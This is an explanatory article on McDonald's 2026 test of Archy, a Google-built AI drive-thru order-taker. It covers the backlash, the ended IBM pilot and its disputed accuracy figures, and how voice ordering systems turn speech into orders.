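# McDonald's 2026 Test of AI Drive-Thru Ordering and the Customer Backlash

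## What is McDonald's testing, and how far has the test got?

Archy is an AI voice that takes drive-thru orders at McDonald's in place of an employee. McDonald's developed it with Google and disclosed in the first week of June 2026, at its Worldwide Convention in Las Vegas, that it was testing Archy at five restaurants in the United States. Axios' *McDonald's revamps growth strategy amid fast-food competition* (2026) reports that the company presented a new strategy to franchisees, suppliers and employees at the convention on Monday 1 June. A restaurant owner then posted a video on X of Archy at work. ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026) described the reaction on social media as largely negative, with many people writing that they preferred a human worker and a few welcoming the change. The people who replied to the video had not necessarily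 ordered from Archy.

The 2026 test is McDonald's second attempt at AI ordering. The first, with IBM, ran at more than 100 restaurants. Fortune (2024) reported that McDonald's ended it in June 2024.

At a drive-thru, the customer stops beside a menu board and speaks into a microphone. The order-taker, usually an employee inside with a headset, greets the driver, enters each item into the till, and makes any changes the customer asks for. They may also suggest a larger size or an extra item (upselling) before sending the car forward to pay and collect the food. The kitchen prepares whatever the order-taker entered, so a mistake in the order can leave the customer with the wrong food. Archy talks to the customer and enters the order instead. In the video that ABC News described, it greets the customer, pauses to process each change, shows the finished order and total on a screen, and tells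 the driver to "pull ahead". Employees still cook the food and hand it over, and they take over the order when Archy cannot finish it, which is known as escalation.

The drive-thru accounts for 70 percent of McDonald's US sales, according to PYMNTS, a news site on payments and commerce. PYMNTS also cites an industry survey, QSR Magazine's 2025 Drive-Thru Report, which found that drive-thru traffic was down 5 to 8 percent throughout 2025. With fewer cars coming, each order matters more, and so does each mistake. The June test is still very small. It covers five restaurants, or roughly one in 2,700, based on the count of about 13,600 US restaurants in *McDonald's gives drive-thru voice AI another shot*, a column in the trade publication Restaurant Business.

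### Archy and ArchIQ

Much of the coverage in June confused two names, ArchIQ and Archy. ArchIQ is McDonald's wider AI system for running restaurants, also built with Google, and Archy is the part of it that talks to customers at the drive-thru. Restaurant Business distinguished them in its report from the convention. But the headline of Stimson (2026), *McDonald's testing AI drive-thru order-taking system called ArchIQ at five locations*, used the wider system's name for the order-taker, and ABC News treated ArchIQ as the ordering platform and "Archy" as its nickname.

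Beyond its voice assistant, ArchIQ tracks stock, monitors kitchen equipment through cameras and uses scales to check that each order is complete before it reaches the customer, according to Constantin (2026) in *McDonald’s tests Archy, its AI drive-thru voice*, which cites the trade publication Restaurant Dive. It also draws up staff schedules, according to Durbin (2026) in the Associated Press report *McDonald’s bets $8.5 billion on a sweeping restaurant makeover*.

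The confusion matters because the parts are at different stages. Durbin reports that 10,000 restaurants worldwide use the scales and that McDonald's wants them in 20,000 by 2028, while the only published figure for Archy is five restaurants. In September the company promised investors that it would deploy ArchIQ "at scale". McDonald's has not announced a decision to put an AI order-taker at every speaker, but a reader who thinks ArchIQ is the name of the voice will interpret the promise that way.

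### The strategy, and who carries it out

ArchIQ is part of McDonald's NEXT, the strategy that chief executive Chris Kempczinski launched in Las Vegas. NEXT has four parts: the menu, relations with consumers, the restaurants, which include ArchIQ, and the people who work in them. It replaces Accelerating the Arches, a plan from the end of 2020 that, according to Quartz, emphasized digital channels, delivery, marketing and more drive-thrus. Kempczinski later argued to investors that fast-food traffic is flat in many markets, so growth has to come from competitors' customers and from more productive restaurants.

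AI was only a small part of the launch message. Kempczinski (2026), in *Our Next Era of Growth & Productivity*, names neither Archy nor ArchIQ. He writes that as more of a visit becomes automated, "there are fewer opportunities for guests to connect with crew", and concludes that the standard of hospitality has to rise. The public learned of the test from other sources. Restaurant Dive reported that McDonald's would test automated order taking so that employees could focus on other tasks, and that the company gave no further details. Quartz, citing CNBC, reported the name and the five locations.

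McDonald's cannot carry out such a plan alone, because it runs few of its own restaurants. Franchisees, who are independent local owners, have about 95 percent of the more than 46,000 worldwide, according to Estrada (2026), in *McDonald’s bets $8.5 billion on a productivity makeover*. They trade under the McDonald's name and pay for most of their own staff and equipment. The company sets the strategy, chooses technology partners such as Google and decides what a restaurant should look like. Kempczinski's message called NEXT "the what" and said the people running the restaurants will "write the how". According to the investor-day release, *McDonald’s Advances NEXT Strategy To Become First Choice for More Customers* (2026), each national market is to set its own path and order of work, taking into account what franchisees can take on and what return they can expect.

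McDonald's and its franchisees will also share the costs. US franchisees typically spend up to $450,000 per decade on required remodelling, Durbin reports, and the new plan adds $800,000 over time. McDonald's will cover part of the increase by lowering rents and contributing capital, under a programme of about $8.5 billion that runs to 2036. These sums cover kitchens, delivery lockers and play areas as well as software, so they do not show what Archy alone costs. Because franchisees pay part of the bill, the pace depends on thousands of separate owners. Ian Borden, the chief financial officer, told investors that the spending would happen as markets and individual franchisees were ready for it.

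Franchisees can also adopt changes before McDonald's has finished testing them. In the autumn, McDonald's began testing two sets of low-priced meals at about 1,900 US restaurants. Franchisees with roughly 4,000 more chose to introduce similar offers before the results were known (Gritton, 2026, *McDonald’s looks to value, digital offers to reignite U.S. growth*). However, a low-priced meal bundle is much easier to adopt than a new ordering system.

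### What McDonald's has confirmed

Much of what people read about Archy in June came from the owner who posted the video, who writes on X as McFranchisee, rather than from McDonald's. According to The Washington Times (2026), in a 5 June article produced with AI assistance, the company confirmed the partnership with Google and the test at five US restaurants but would not disclose which five. The article attributed to McFranchisee the claims that Archy worked in English and Spanish, had handled more than a million transactions, and completed about 90 percent of them without human help. McFranchisee also said that every US McDonald's was receiving Google computer hardware ahead of a wider launch and, according to ABC News, that Archy could respond when a returning customer asked for "my usual".

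Some of this has held up, so McFranchisee evidently knew something about the plans. McDonald's itself presented Archy as bilingual at the investor day in September. Constantin reports that thousands of McDonald's locations had the Google machines by then, and that the company expected to finish installing them across the US in 2027. The machines are known as edge computers because they process data inside the restaurant.

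The million transactions are harder to reconcile with a test at five restaurants. McDonald's serves more than 70 million customers a day, or about 1,500 per restaurant. At that rate, five restaurants would need more than four months to reach a million, even if every customer, including those at the counter, ordered through Archy. US restaurants may well be busier than the world average. Still, either the trial had been running for months before the convention or the count included other sites, and McDonald's has not said publicly which.

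The 90 percent figure comes from more than one source and doesn't always measure the same thing. McFranchisee used it for orders that needed no escalation. AI Coachella Valley's *McDonald’s Relaunches Drive-Thru Voice AI With Google-Powered ARCHY Pilot* (2026), a secondhand source, reports that Kempczinski told the Los Angeles Times in the same week that the system was about 90 percent accurate. The company gave a similar accuracy figure in September.

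These may be different measurements. The completion rate is the share of orders that the AI finishes without escalation, whether right or wrong. Order accuracy is the share of orders that match what the customer asked for. If Archy records a Diet Coke as a Coke and nobody notices, the order is complete but inaccurate. If an employee steps in and corrects the drink, the order is accurate but no longer counts as completed by the AI. Some studies of accuracy check the order as the system recorded it, while others check the food in the bag. ArchIQ's scales help only with checking the bag. They can detect a missing burger, but they can't detect that Archy recorded the wrong burger if the bag matches the record.

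### From June to December 2026

- 1 June: McDonald's launches NEXT in Las Vegas and makes the five-restaurant test public. It sets no timeline for wider use.
- 23 September: at an investor day in Chicago, McDonald's presents Archy again, now with an accuracy figure, and commits itself to deploying ArchIQ at scale. Kempczinski tells the audience that customers in the test have responded positively.
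- 26 September: Constantin reports that ArchIQ's tools will arrive in stages from 2027, that McDonald's has not said how many restaurants use Archy, and that it has given no date for a full launch.
- October: a headline on Fortune's *McDonald's* page still describes AI ordering at the chain as a test.
- 4 November: with US comparable sales down 0.2 percent in the third quarter, Kempczinski says the company will "continue investing behind McDonald's Next at scale", as Gritton reports.

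The figure of five restaurants dates from June, and no newer announcement about Archy had appeared by early December. The number may have grown since, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

McDonald's has disclosed more about its test of low-priced meals than about its test of Archy. For the meals, it gave the number of restaurants, a length of eight weeks, the questions the results are to answer (which offer customers prefer, whether it works in the kitchen, and whether it brings in lasting extra sales) and a target of early 2027 for a national programme. For Archy, it has published neither a current restaurant count nor a launch date. The public record fits two explanations: McDonald's knows the technology is not ready, or it sees no advantage in publicising a test that drew so much hostility the first time people heard of it.

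McDonald's has not disclosed the five test locations, which also makes it hard to say how far good results there would apply to the other 13,595 restaurants. The Restaurant Business column points out that the chain has restaurants in New York City and rural Iowa, on the Texas border and in Montana, and that dialects and ways of ordering differ among them. Five sites could cover a fair part of that range if McDonald's chose them to do so, or hardly any of it if they are all in the suburbs of one city.

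US restaurants are getting the edge computers that Archy runs on before any decision about voice ordering. If installation stays on schedule, the restaurants will have them by the end of 2027, whether or not Archy has worked well in testing. The rest of ArchIQ uses the same computers, so having one doesn't mean a restaurant is about to get an AI order-taker. But an owner who already has the computer would presumably not have to buy another to run Archy.

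## How does the system turn speech into an order?

McDonald's has published little about how Archy works beyond the partnership with Google and Archy's ability to take orders in English and Spanish. Constantin describes ArchIQ as generative AI (AI that composes its own sentences).

The franchisee's video that ABC News described shows only the customer's side, from the greeting to the finished order on the screen. The franchisee chose what to post, and one clip isn't enough to judge how well Archy handles a loud engine or an unclear request.

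The rest has to be inferred, because McDonald's has not disclosed which Google model Archy uses, whether it uses more than one, what quantities it accepts, or what makes it hand an order to an employee. The most similar system is probably FreshAI, the order-taker at Wendy's. Fortune reported in 2024 that FreshAI uses Google Cloud's large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language, and that it also works in English and Spanish. The best documented similar system is an IBM order-taker, which *Transforming NLU with Babylon* (Varzaneh, Voladoddi and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail. IBM was McDonald's partner in the earlier test, but the paper doesn't name the restaurant chain involved, and Google's design may be quite different.

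### From the car to the words

A driver might say, "Two McDoubles, no pickles on one, actually make that a meal." A McDouble is a burger with two patties, and a meal adds fries and a drink.

Before the driver speaks, the system has to detect the car, commonly with a camera or a wire loop under the lane that responds to the vehicle's metal. The signal starts the greeting and opens a new order. If the sensor misses the car, the driver waits in silence. If the system fails to close the previous order, for instance after someone drives off without finishing, it can add the next driver's items to that order.

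The microphone then picks up everything near it, including the engine, the radio and the children in the back seat. Software can reduce a steady sound such as an idling engine fairly well, because the sound hardly changes. A second voice is harder to remove because it is the same kind of sound as the first. Removing it may also be wrong, because a passenger who says "I want nuggets" could be ordering or arguing with the driver. Mistakes here add unwanted items to the order or leave out requested ones.

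The system also has to decide when the driver has finished speaking, which software usually does by listening for a short silence. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI agents that negotiate freight prices by phone, two of which came with minimum silences of 0.2 and 0.55 seconds. The paper cites research showing that people in conversation most often leave a gap of no more than 0.2 seconds between speakers. A short wait lets the system reply quickly, but it may start answering while a driver who has said "two McDoubles" is still reading the menu board.

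Voice systems often handle pauses like that badly. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 100 recordings of real people who hesitated, corrected themselves and said "um". When a request had a pause in the middle, the systems completed it correctly between 33 and 56 percent of the time. Drivers also pause while ordering, but these percentages don't carry over to drive-thru orders because the tasks were things like booking flights and changing payment details.

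The next step is speech recognition. Many systems turn the sound into words, but IBM's turns it into phonemes, the units of sound that make up words, so that a misheard word still gives some clues to what was said. In one of IBM's examples, the recogniser garbled "macadamia nuts" into "meadam nuts". The model IBM chose for the step after that still recorded macadamia nuts, while a simpler one left them out.

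Which word the recogniser gets wrong matters more than how many it gets wrong. Dropping either "a" or "no" from the driver's eleven-word sentence gives the same error rate, one word in eleven, but dropping "a" doesn't affect the order, while dropping "no" gives pickles to a customer who asked for none. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents for businesses, makes this point about confirmation codes, which are useless with one wrong character even though they score almost perfectly on word errors.

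### From the words to the order

Even perfectly recognised words are not yet an order. Software has to turn them into entries that a till can process, each with an item, a quantity, perhaps a size, and any additions or removals. IBM's system translates the sounds into a string of short codes, and another program uses the codes to update a running record of the order. For the two McDoubles, the record would develop roughly like this:

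| What the driver says | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| "Two McDoubles" | 2 McDoubles |
| "no pickles on one" | 1 McDouble; 1 McDouble without pickles |
| "actually make that a meal" | Unclear: which burger becomes a meal, and with which drink? |

In the last request, "that" could mean the burger without pickles, the other burger, or both. A good human order-taker would ask what the customer meant, and software should too. If it guesses, it will get some orders wrong even if it recognises every word.

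The system can also attach a number or a change to the wrong item. One model IBM tried turned two scoops in a waffle cone into two separate items with one scoop each, and an "ice cream cone" into ice cream plus a cone. The same kind of error would take the pickles off both McDoubles, or read "one" as a third burger. Repetition also causes errors. Varzaneh and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants one cookie but says "cookie uh cookie ... chocolate".

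A mid-sentence correction, signalled by a word like "actually", may be the hardest part of an order for the system to handle. In a test by Lin and colleagues, 21 of the scenarios involved a speaker who changed a request halfway through. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, handled 59 percent of these corrections. A conventional chain of separate programs (one to recognise speech, one to work out the response, one to speak it) handled 18 percent.

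In one recording, a speaker asked for a flight to Rome and then changed it to Milan, and two systems missed the correction for different reasons. Google's Gemini Live 3.1 started searching for Rome more than two seconds before the speaker finished, and it never switched. The chain also searched for Rome, because its recogniser had finalised its transcript before the correction came, so the language model never received the word "Milan". IBM's order-taker avoids some of these errors by interpreting everything the customer says in one turn together. It turns a request for two chocolate chip cookies, "actually no", two peanut butter cookies instead, into two additions and one deletion.

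Mistakes are easier to fix in a drive-thru order than in a flight booking, because a wrong item is easy to remove from the screen once somebody notices it.

### Into the till and back to the customer

A language model normally sends a structured request, known as a tool call, to another program instead of changing the till itself. That program then looks up a price or adds an item. This is useful because the other program can follow fixed rules, whatever the language model produces.

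The most important of those rules come from the menu. For the software, the menu can be structured data that lists each item's code, price, sizes, permitted changes and hours of sale. The program can then reject anything that isn't on the list. PYMNTS recounts a viral video from the IBM test at McDonald's that showed butter added to an ice cream order. If the data for ice cream has no option for butter, that entry can't reach the kitchen.

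The list has to match what the restaurant can sell. If the restaurant doesn't sell a McDouble meal, the system should offer the burger, fries and drink separately. If the fries have run out, the system should tell the driver before the car reaches the window. ArchIQ tracks stock, so Archy could in principle use its records, but McDonald's has not said that it does.

Structured data can't catch an error that is itself a valid order. A McChicken in place of a McDouble passes every check, and so do nine sweet teas. Quantity limits help with the teas, and they should also stop requests like the 18,000 waters that Restaurant Business reports a man ordered at Taco Bell. The right limit is hard to choose because nine teas could be a mistake or an order for a softball team. When an order exceeds the limit, the system should therefore ask the customer about it or bring in an employee, not simply refuse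 it.

A caller can't talk a language model out of a limit that a separate program enforces. Popoca Moran and colleagues set a maximum price of 21,000 pesos for their freight agents, but stored it only in the pricing tool, not in the language model's instructions. The tool answered each proposed price with "accepted" or "rejected". A restaurant could protect its quantities and prices in the same way.

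The customer makes the last check. Archy shows the finished order on a screen, and other systems read it aloud, so the driver can compare it with what they wanted, which no program can do. For example, a driver who wanted two McDouble meals could notice that Archy had made only one of the McDoubles a meal.

A read-back works only if the reply to it is clear. In the freight calls, the experimenters played an "ok" over the agent's speech, as people do to show they are listening. The two agents built from separate programs sometimes took it as acceptance of the deal, one in 3 of 15 calls and the other in 2 of 15. The third agent, a single speech model, never did. Those numbers are small, but drivers often say "ok" and "yeah". Suggesting extra items raises the risk, since a stray "yeah" after "would you like an apple pie?" can add a pie to the order. A screen helps because the driver can see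 the pie on it before pulling ahead.

The system should hand uncertain orders to an employee. Designers can trigger this handoff when the recogniser gives a low confidence score, a second attempt at the same item fails, a request isn't on the menu, or a customer asks for a person. If the triggers are too sensitive, employees spend time on orders the system would have gotten right, and if they aren't sensitive enough, wrong orders go through. Triggers based on confidence can't catch errors that receive a high score, such as when the recogniser outputs "McChicken" with high confidence but the customer asked for something else.

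After that, the kitchen can still make mistakes. ArchIQ's scales catch some of them by comparing an order's expected and actual weights, according to Process Excellence Network's *McDonald’s digital transformation is redefining fast food*. But a few slices of pickle weigh so little that the scales would probably not detect them if the kitchen left them on.

### One model or several

IBM's order-taker is a chain of separate programs. Other systems use a single model that takes in sound and produces sound, with no written transcript in between. Hybrids use a model that takes in the customer's speech directly and a separate program that speaks the reply. *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a comparison of voice agents, notes that separate components are often easier to control or replace, while a single model can reduce delay and keep information that a transcript loses. At a drive-thru, this information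 could be the rising tone that turns "a large Coke" into a question.

Single models were faster in three tests from 2026, though by very different margins. One test, in the technical tutorial *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), measured how soon each design first produced sound.

| Test | What it timed | Separate programs | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | End of the request to the answer, often after several tool calls | 10.1 s | 4.3 to 8.4 s |
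| Popoca Moran and colleagues | End of the caller's speech to a substantive reply | 2.6 and 3.1 s | 2.4 s |
| *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* | Time to the first sound | 0.76 s | 0.70 s |

The large gap in the test by Lin and colleagues is partly due to their choice of components, which included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. With newer components, the gap nearly closes. In the freight calls, the single model was 0.17 seconds faster than the faster chain, a difference that could be due to chance. A tool call added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds in every design, more than any difference between the designs. The pauses in the Archy video could therefore come from looking up and changing items as easily as from processing speech, so they don't show which design Google chose.

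Developers can hide some of the delay from a tool call by starting it before the customer has finished speaking. *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent through Speculative Execution* (2026) tried this with a voice agent running entirely on the user's device and cut the median wait from 5.79 to 4.60 seconds. If the early guess is no use, the system falls back on the normal route. An early call is safer for looking up a meal's price than for adding the meal to the order, since the driver might change their mind.

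The two chains in the freight test got about 13 percent of spoken amounts wrong, compared with 3 percent for the single model, even though the chains' overall word error rates were only 5 to 6 percent. A wrong quantity is one of the worst mistakes in an order. However, all the recordings came from one speaker with a headset microphone, so error rates could be quite different at a drive-thru with many voices and a running engine.

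Neither design is generally better at handling accents and noise. Bogavelli and colleagues tested 12 systems of all three kinds on simulated calls to airlines and to personnel and IT departments, and added accents and background noise. Average scores fell by as much as 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the size of the drop depended on the system and the measure as well as the design. The systems also often failed on one attempt at a task that they had passed on another. A drive-thru system with the same problem could make a mistake on an order it had previously taken correctly.

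Evidence on switching between languages is thinner. The freight test was entirely in Spanish, and the one by Lin and colleagues used English speakers, some with Korean or Russian backgrounds. Neither shows what happens when a driver starts in English and asks for "sin pepinillos" (no pickles) halfway through. A chain of separate models has to handle the switch three times, when it recognises the words, interprets them and chooses a language for the reply, and a mistake in the first step carries through to the last. A single model avoids those handovers, which may help. McDonald's has not said whether Archy's customers can mix English and Spanish in one order.

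A single model can make tool calls without replying to the customer. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest system that Lin and colleagues tested, but it gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 recordings, even though it had made its tool calls in most of those cases. At a drive-thru, items would appear on the screen while the speaker stayed silent. The chain of separate models replied every time but completed only 45 percent of tasks correctly, compared with 60 percent for GPT-Realtime. McDonald's has not said whether Archy uses any version of Gemini Live, and newer versions may not have this fault.

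A restaurant might still reasonably prefer a chain of programs. When an order goes wrong, engineers can read the transcript to see whether the recogniser misheard "no" or a later program ignored it, and then replace only the faulty part. With a single model, they can replay the audio and inspect the tool calls, but they have no intermediate step to examine.

### The computers in the restaurant

The Google machines going into McDonald's restaurants can shorten the wait because the sound doesn't have to travel to a distant data centre and back. In the freight test, the single model ran on OpenAI's servers and, by its own timestamps, began to answer 0.8 seconds after the caller stopped speaking, but the caller waited about 2.4 seconds. The audio's round trip through OpenAI's service accounted for nearly 1.4 seconds of the difference. Some of that time may have been spent on processing within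 the service rather than travel, so a computer in the restaurant wouldn't necessarily save all of it.

A local computer can also keep working when the internet connection fails. IBM designed its order-taker to run in the restaurant without a cloud connection. Process Excellence Network reports that Brian Rice, McDonald's chief information officer, listed "greater uptime" among the benefits of the edge computers, although he was talking about kitchens.

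The drawback is that a restaurant computer has far less processing power than a data centre. IBM therefore built a small, specialised model that interpreted a customer's turn in 0.08 seconds on a single processor core. Two general-purpose language models took 1.3 and 1.8 seconds and sometimes produced codes that didn't exist. Single speech models can need far more processing power. The only one that could run entirely on the technical tutorial's own hardware took about 146 seconds to produce a sound.

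Google may therefore run quick tasks in the restaurant and a larger model in a data centre. Rice told investors in September that the edge computers allow "our AI models to make accurate split-second decisions", which suggests that at least some models run on site. But he could have been referring to the cameras and scales rather than Archy, and McDonald's has not published how the work is divided between the restaurant and the data centre.

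McDonald's has not published an exact count of the computers. The "thousands" of locations that Constantin reports could be most of the US restaurants or a small share of them, and some may be abroad. McDonald's expects to finish the US installation in 2027. Restaurants will presumably keep these computers for years after that, so later versions of Archy will have to run on them, rely more on Google's data centres, or be delayed until McDonald's and its franchisees pay for new ones.

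## Why did McDonald's end its earlier test with IBM?

When McDonald's ended the test in June 2024, it said only that it wanted to explore voice ordering "more broadly". It has never publicly named a fault in the IBM system. The most likely explanation is that the system made too many mistakes for what it cost to run. Outside analysts put its order accuracy at a little over 80 percent, and McDonald's wanted at least 95 percent before using it widely.

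### From a start-up to IBM

The software came from Apprente, a start-up in Mountain View, California, that specialised in long spoken orders in different languages and accents. On 10 September 2019, McDonald's (2019) announced an agreement to buy the company after trying its product in test restaurants. McDonald's expected the software to make drive-thru orders faster and more accurate, and thought it might later work in kiosks and the mobile app. Apprente's staff became the first members of a new in-house group, McD Tech Labs.

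By June 2021 the system was taking orders at about ten drive-thrus in the Chicago area, where it soon drew a lawsuit over customers' voiceprints. Chris Kempczinski, the chief executive, told investors that he expected drive-thrus to use a voice system like this in five years, but not in the next year or so. *McDonald's tests automated drive-thru order-taking in Chicago area* (Ruggless, 2021) also reported his view that McDonald's shouldn't own such technology for long. He said the company would buy a business, speed up its work, and then find a partner to roll out the technology more widely.

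McDonald's found that partner within five months. On 27 October 2021, the two companies announced in the *Joint Statement from McDonald's and IBM* that IBM would acquire McD Tech Labs and adapt the system to more languages, dialects and menus. Restaurant Dive reported that Kempczinski said this work was beyond McDonald's core competencies.

FOX 9's *McDonald’s testing AI-powered drive-thrus* quotes a less favorable account of the sale from McFranchisee, the owner who posted the Archy video. The owner wrote that McDonald's sold its in-house model to IBM and moved on because it "wasn’t good enough for our needs". Both accounts may be partly right, since software can work well enough at ten restaurants and still be far from ready for 14,000. But McDonald's kept testing the system with IBM for more than two years after the 2021 sale, rather than moving on.

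IBM acquired the technology, but almost all of the former Apprente team that had built it left to start another voice company, Tenyx, according to *McDonald’s Expands Drive-Thru Voice Assistant Pilot After IBM’s McD Tech Acquisition* (2022). Their departure probably hurt the project, although nobody has published evidence that it held the system back.

The test grew to 24 restaurants in Illinois by June 2022 and to more than 100 by June 2024. Some later articles wrongly suggest that it started with 100.

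### What the accuracy figures measured

Only a few figures from the test became public. Kempczinski gave the first two, and the later ones came from Peter Saleh, a restaurant analyst at the brokerage BTIG, who gathered information from franchisees.

| Date | Who gave it | Restaurants | Figure | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Kempczinski | About 10 | About 85% | Accuracy, with no published definition |
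| June 2021 | Kempczinski | About 10 | About 80% | Share of orders the AI could take (completion rate) |
| June 2022 | BTIG | 24 | Low 80s | Order accuracy |
| 2023 | BTIG | Not given | Low to mid 80s | Accuracy, with no published definition |

The 2022 figure and the target of 95 percent or more appeared in a BTIG report that Restaurant Dive received. The last figure is third-hand, because Dodds (2024), in *McOver! McDonald's ends its AI program for drive-throughs*, took it from CNBC, which was quoting Saleh.

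None of these sources explains how anyone checked the orders, so an accuracy of 85 percent could refer to the order on the screen or the food in the bag. It is also unclear which orders Kempczinski's 85 percent covered. If it covered only orders the AI finished, then out of every 100 cars, the AI took 68 orders correctly and 12 incorrectly, and employees took the other 20. If it covered every order, including those that employees took over, 15 out of 100 were still wrong.

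Even with that uncertainty, accuracy clearly wasn't approaching the target. Going from 85 to 95 percent means cutting wrong orders by two-thirds, from 150 in every thousand to 50, and the published figures show no gain between 2021 and 2023. The system may have improved while moving into harder restaurants, with more accents or busier lanes, which would hide the progress in an average. But that would have done little to reassure McDonald's as it decided whether to install the system in 14,000 restaurants.

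The completion rate depended on the employees as well as the software. Kempczinski said that crews at first often jumped in as soon as they heard a question or a pause, so too few orders went through the AI. McDonald's had to train them to keep their "hands off the steering wheel". The AI might therefore have finished some of the orders that employees took over in the early days.

### The 20 percent error rate

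Articles about Archy often say the IBM system had a 20 percent error rate. Clownfish TV's *McDonald’s to replace drive-thru workers with AI called Archy?*, for example, credits the figure to a June 2026 article in Inc. The figure has no known original source. It isn't among the figures Kempczinski or BTIG gave, and McDonald's declined to discuss the system's accuracy when the test ended.

The figure probably started as the completion rate. In 2021 the AI could take about four-fifths of orders. Restaurant Dive correctly described the rest as orders that needed an employee to intervene, which doesn't necessarily mean they were wrong.

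By June 2022, order accuracy was already being confused with the share of orders completed without human help. *McDonald’s Expands Drive-Thru Voice Assistant Pilot After IBM’s McD Tech Acquisition* put accuracy at around 80 percent and said this was basically Kempczinski's figure from the year before, with one in five orders still needing a human. But Kempczinski had put accuracy at 85 percent, and his 80 percent figure was for completion. The confusion made it possible to mistake the remaining 20 percent for an error rate.

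The popular figure may also come from rounding, because accuracy in the low 80s means nearly 20 percent of orders were wrong. It may be close for 2022, but it is not a measured error rate for the whole test of more than 100 restaurants.

### What went wrong in the videos

Customers' videos made the test famous. They show how the system failed, but not how often. A hundred McDonald's restaurants probably take tens of thousands of drive-thru orders a day, and few people film the ones that go well.

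*McDonald's new A.I. ordering system isn't going exactly to plan* (Pringle, 2023) describes two of the best-known cases. In the first, Ren Adams wanted a hash brown, a sweet tea and a Coke at a restaurant with two ordering lanes. A car pulled up in the other lane, and a Diet Coke ordered from that car appeared on her screen. Adams said that when she told the AI she had no Diet Coke, it removed the drink and changed her order to nine sweet teas.

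The system first added one driver's words to another driver's order, either because a microphone picked up both cars or because the software mixed up the lanes. It then mishandled the correction, perhaps because it registered "no" as "nine", though only IBM's records could confirm that. Adams's screenshot still includes a large Diet Coke, so she may not have remembered every step exactly.

In the second video, Madilynn Cameron asks for a large water and a cup of ice cream, and the AI keeps adding items, including butter, ketchup and finally a caramel sundae. Pringle counts two pats of butter and four sides of ketchup among the unwanted items, which suggests that the system entered them separately, although people often retell this as butter on ice cream. If the system did enter them separately, a rule against buttered ice cream wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because a restaurant can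 hand out both butter and ketchup.

More seriously, Cameron objected several times and the AI carried on. Repeated objections are a good reason for an employee to step in, but Pringle doesn't mention anyone doing so. Crews in the first ten restaurants had learned to hold back, and if they wait too long, the customer is left arguing with a machine. It is unknown whether the crew waited too long here.

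Adams and Cameron both drove away, so neither seems to have paid for the unwanted items. The restaurant lost a sale and got some bad publicity.

A third video, also from 2023, appears to show the AI adding one order of chicken nuggets after another while the people in the car laugh and ask it to stop. ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM* describes the scene, and Restaurant Online's *Do you want bacon with your ice cream?* (2024) values the unwanted nuggets in one such order at £166. The laughter may have made the speech harder to recognise, but a limit on quantity or price should still have stopped the order long before it reached that amount.

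The videos are weak evidence about why the test ended. The two that Pringle describes had spread by February 2023, and McDonald's kept the system running for another 16 months.

### The decision in June 2024

On 13 June 2024, Mason Smoot, chief restaurant officer for McDonald's USA, told franchisees by email that the partnership with IBM on automated ordering was ending. The system was to be switched off in every test restaurant by 26 July. Restaurant Business obtained the email and broke the news in *McDonald's is ending its drive-thru AI test*.

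Nation's Restaurant News' *McDonald's is ending its AI drive-thru test with IBM* gives the end of the year instead. The difference probably comes from McDonald's public statement that its global partnership with IBM would not continue "beyond this year". That statement described the agreement, while Smoot's date applied to the machines in the restaurants.

Smoot wrote that there had been "successes to date" but that McDonald's saw an opportunity to explore other voice-ordering products. The company said its work with IBM had made it confident that voice ordering would be part of its restaurants' future, and it promised a decision on a future system by the end of 2024. The public didn't hear about Archy until June 2026.

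This is more a plan than a reason for ending the test. McDonald's had wanted to learn whether the technology could speed up service and simplify the crew's work, but it didn't publish an answer to either question. Morris (2024), in *McDonald’s just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*, noted that it was unclear whether the system had sped up orders. IBM called the technology "fast and accurate in some of the most demanding conditions" and said it was talking to other chains, but it gave no figures either.

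Unnamed people familiar with the technology told CNBC more specifically that it had trouble with accents and dialects, according to ABC News. The sources are anonymous, but their account fits what was already known. McDonald's bought Apprente partly for its work on accents, and two years later dialects were still among the problems IBM was to work on.

Cost was the other reason. According to Dodds, Saleh wrote in 2023 that operating costs were high and that franchisees weren't finding much value in the test. The two problems make each other worse, because if one order in five needs an employee and nobody can predict which one, the restaurant has to keep somebody near a headset while also paying for the software.

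McDonald's had also begun a multi-year partnership with Google Cloud in December 2023 that included generative AI for its restaurants. Having that alternative would have made it easier to give up on IBM, but no published document shows that McDonald's had chosen Google for voice ordering by June 2024.

Inaccuracy and cost remain the best-supported explanation because Saleh reported both before the test ended, when nobody was yet looking for reasons. McDonald's has not confirmed this explanation, a fact that later coverage often omits. For example, Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026) presents poor accuracy as the established reason for ending the IBM test.

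### What is different in 2026

The new kind of model is the change most likely to help with the old faults. McDonald's and IBM described their system in terms of natural language processing (software that interprets ordinary speech or text) and Watson, IBM's AI brand. Archy uses generative AI. A large language model has learned from a far wider range of phrasing than a small model trained on restaurant orders, so it should be better at understanding regional ways of ordering and customers who answer a question about toppings with "none, nothing, nada".

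Accents and mid-sentence corrections will probably remain difficult, as they were for the systems that Bogavelli and colleagues and Lin and colleagues tested.

Google, the new partner, matters mainly for its technology. It has also worked on Wendy's AI order-taker, so it isn't new to drive-thrus. McDonald's is still relying on an outside company, as it did with IBM.

The edge computers affect cost and delay more than accuracy. The order-taker in IBM's published design could also run inside the restaurant, so local computing may not be new. But the same Google machine now runs the rest of ArchIQ too, so McDonald's no longer has to justify the whole expense through voice ordering alone. A faster computer won't keep a Diet Coke ordered in the next lane off the screen if the microphone picks up both cars. McDonald's has not said whether it has changed the microphones or the way the system separates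 the lanes.

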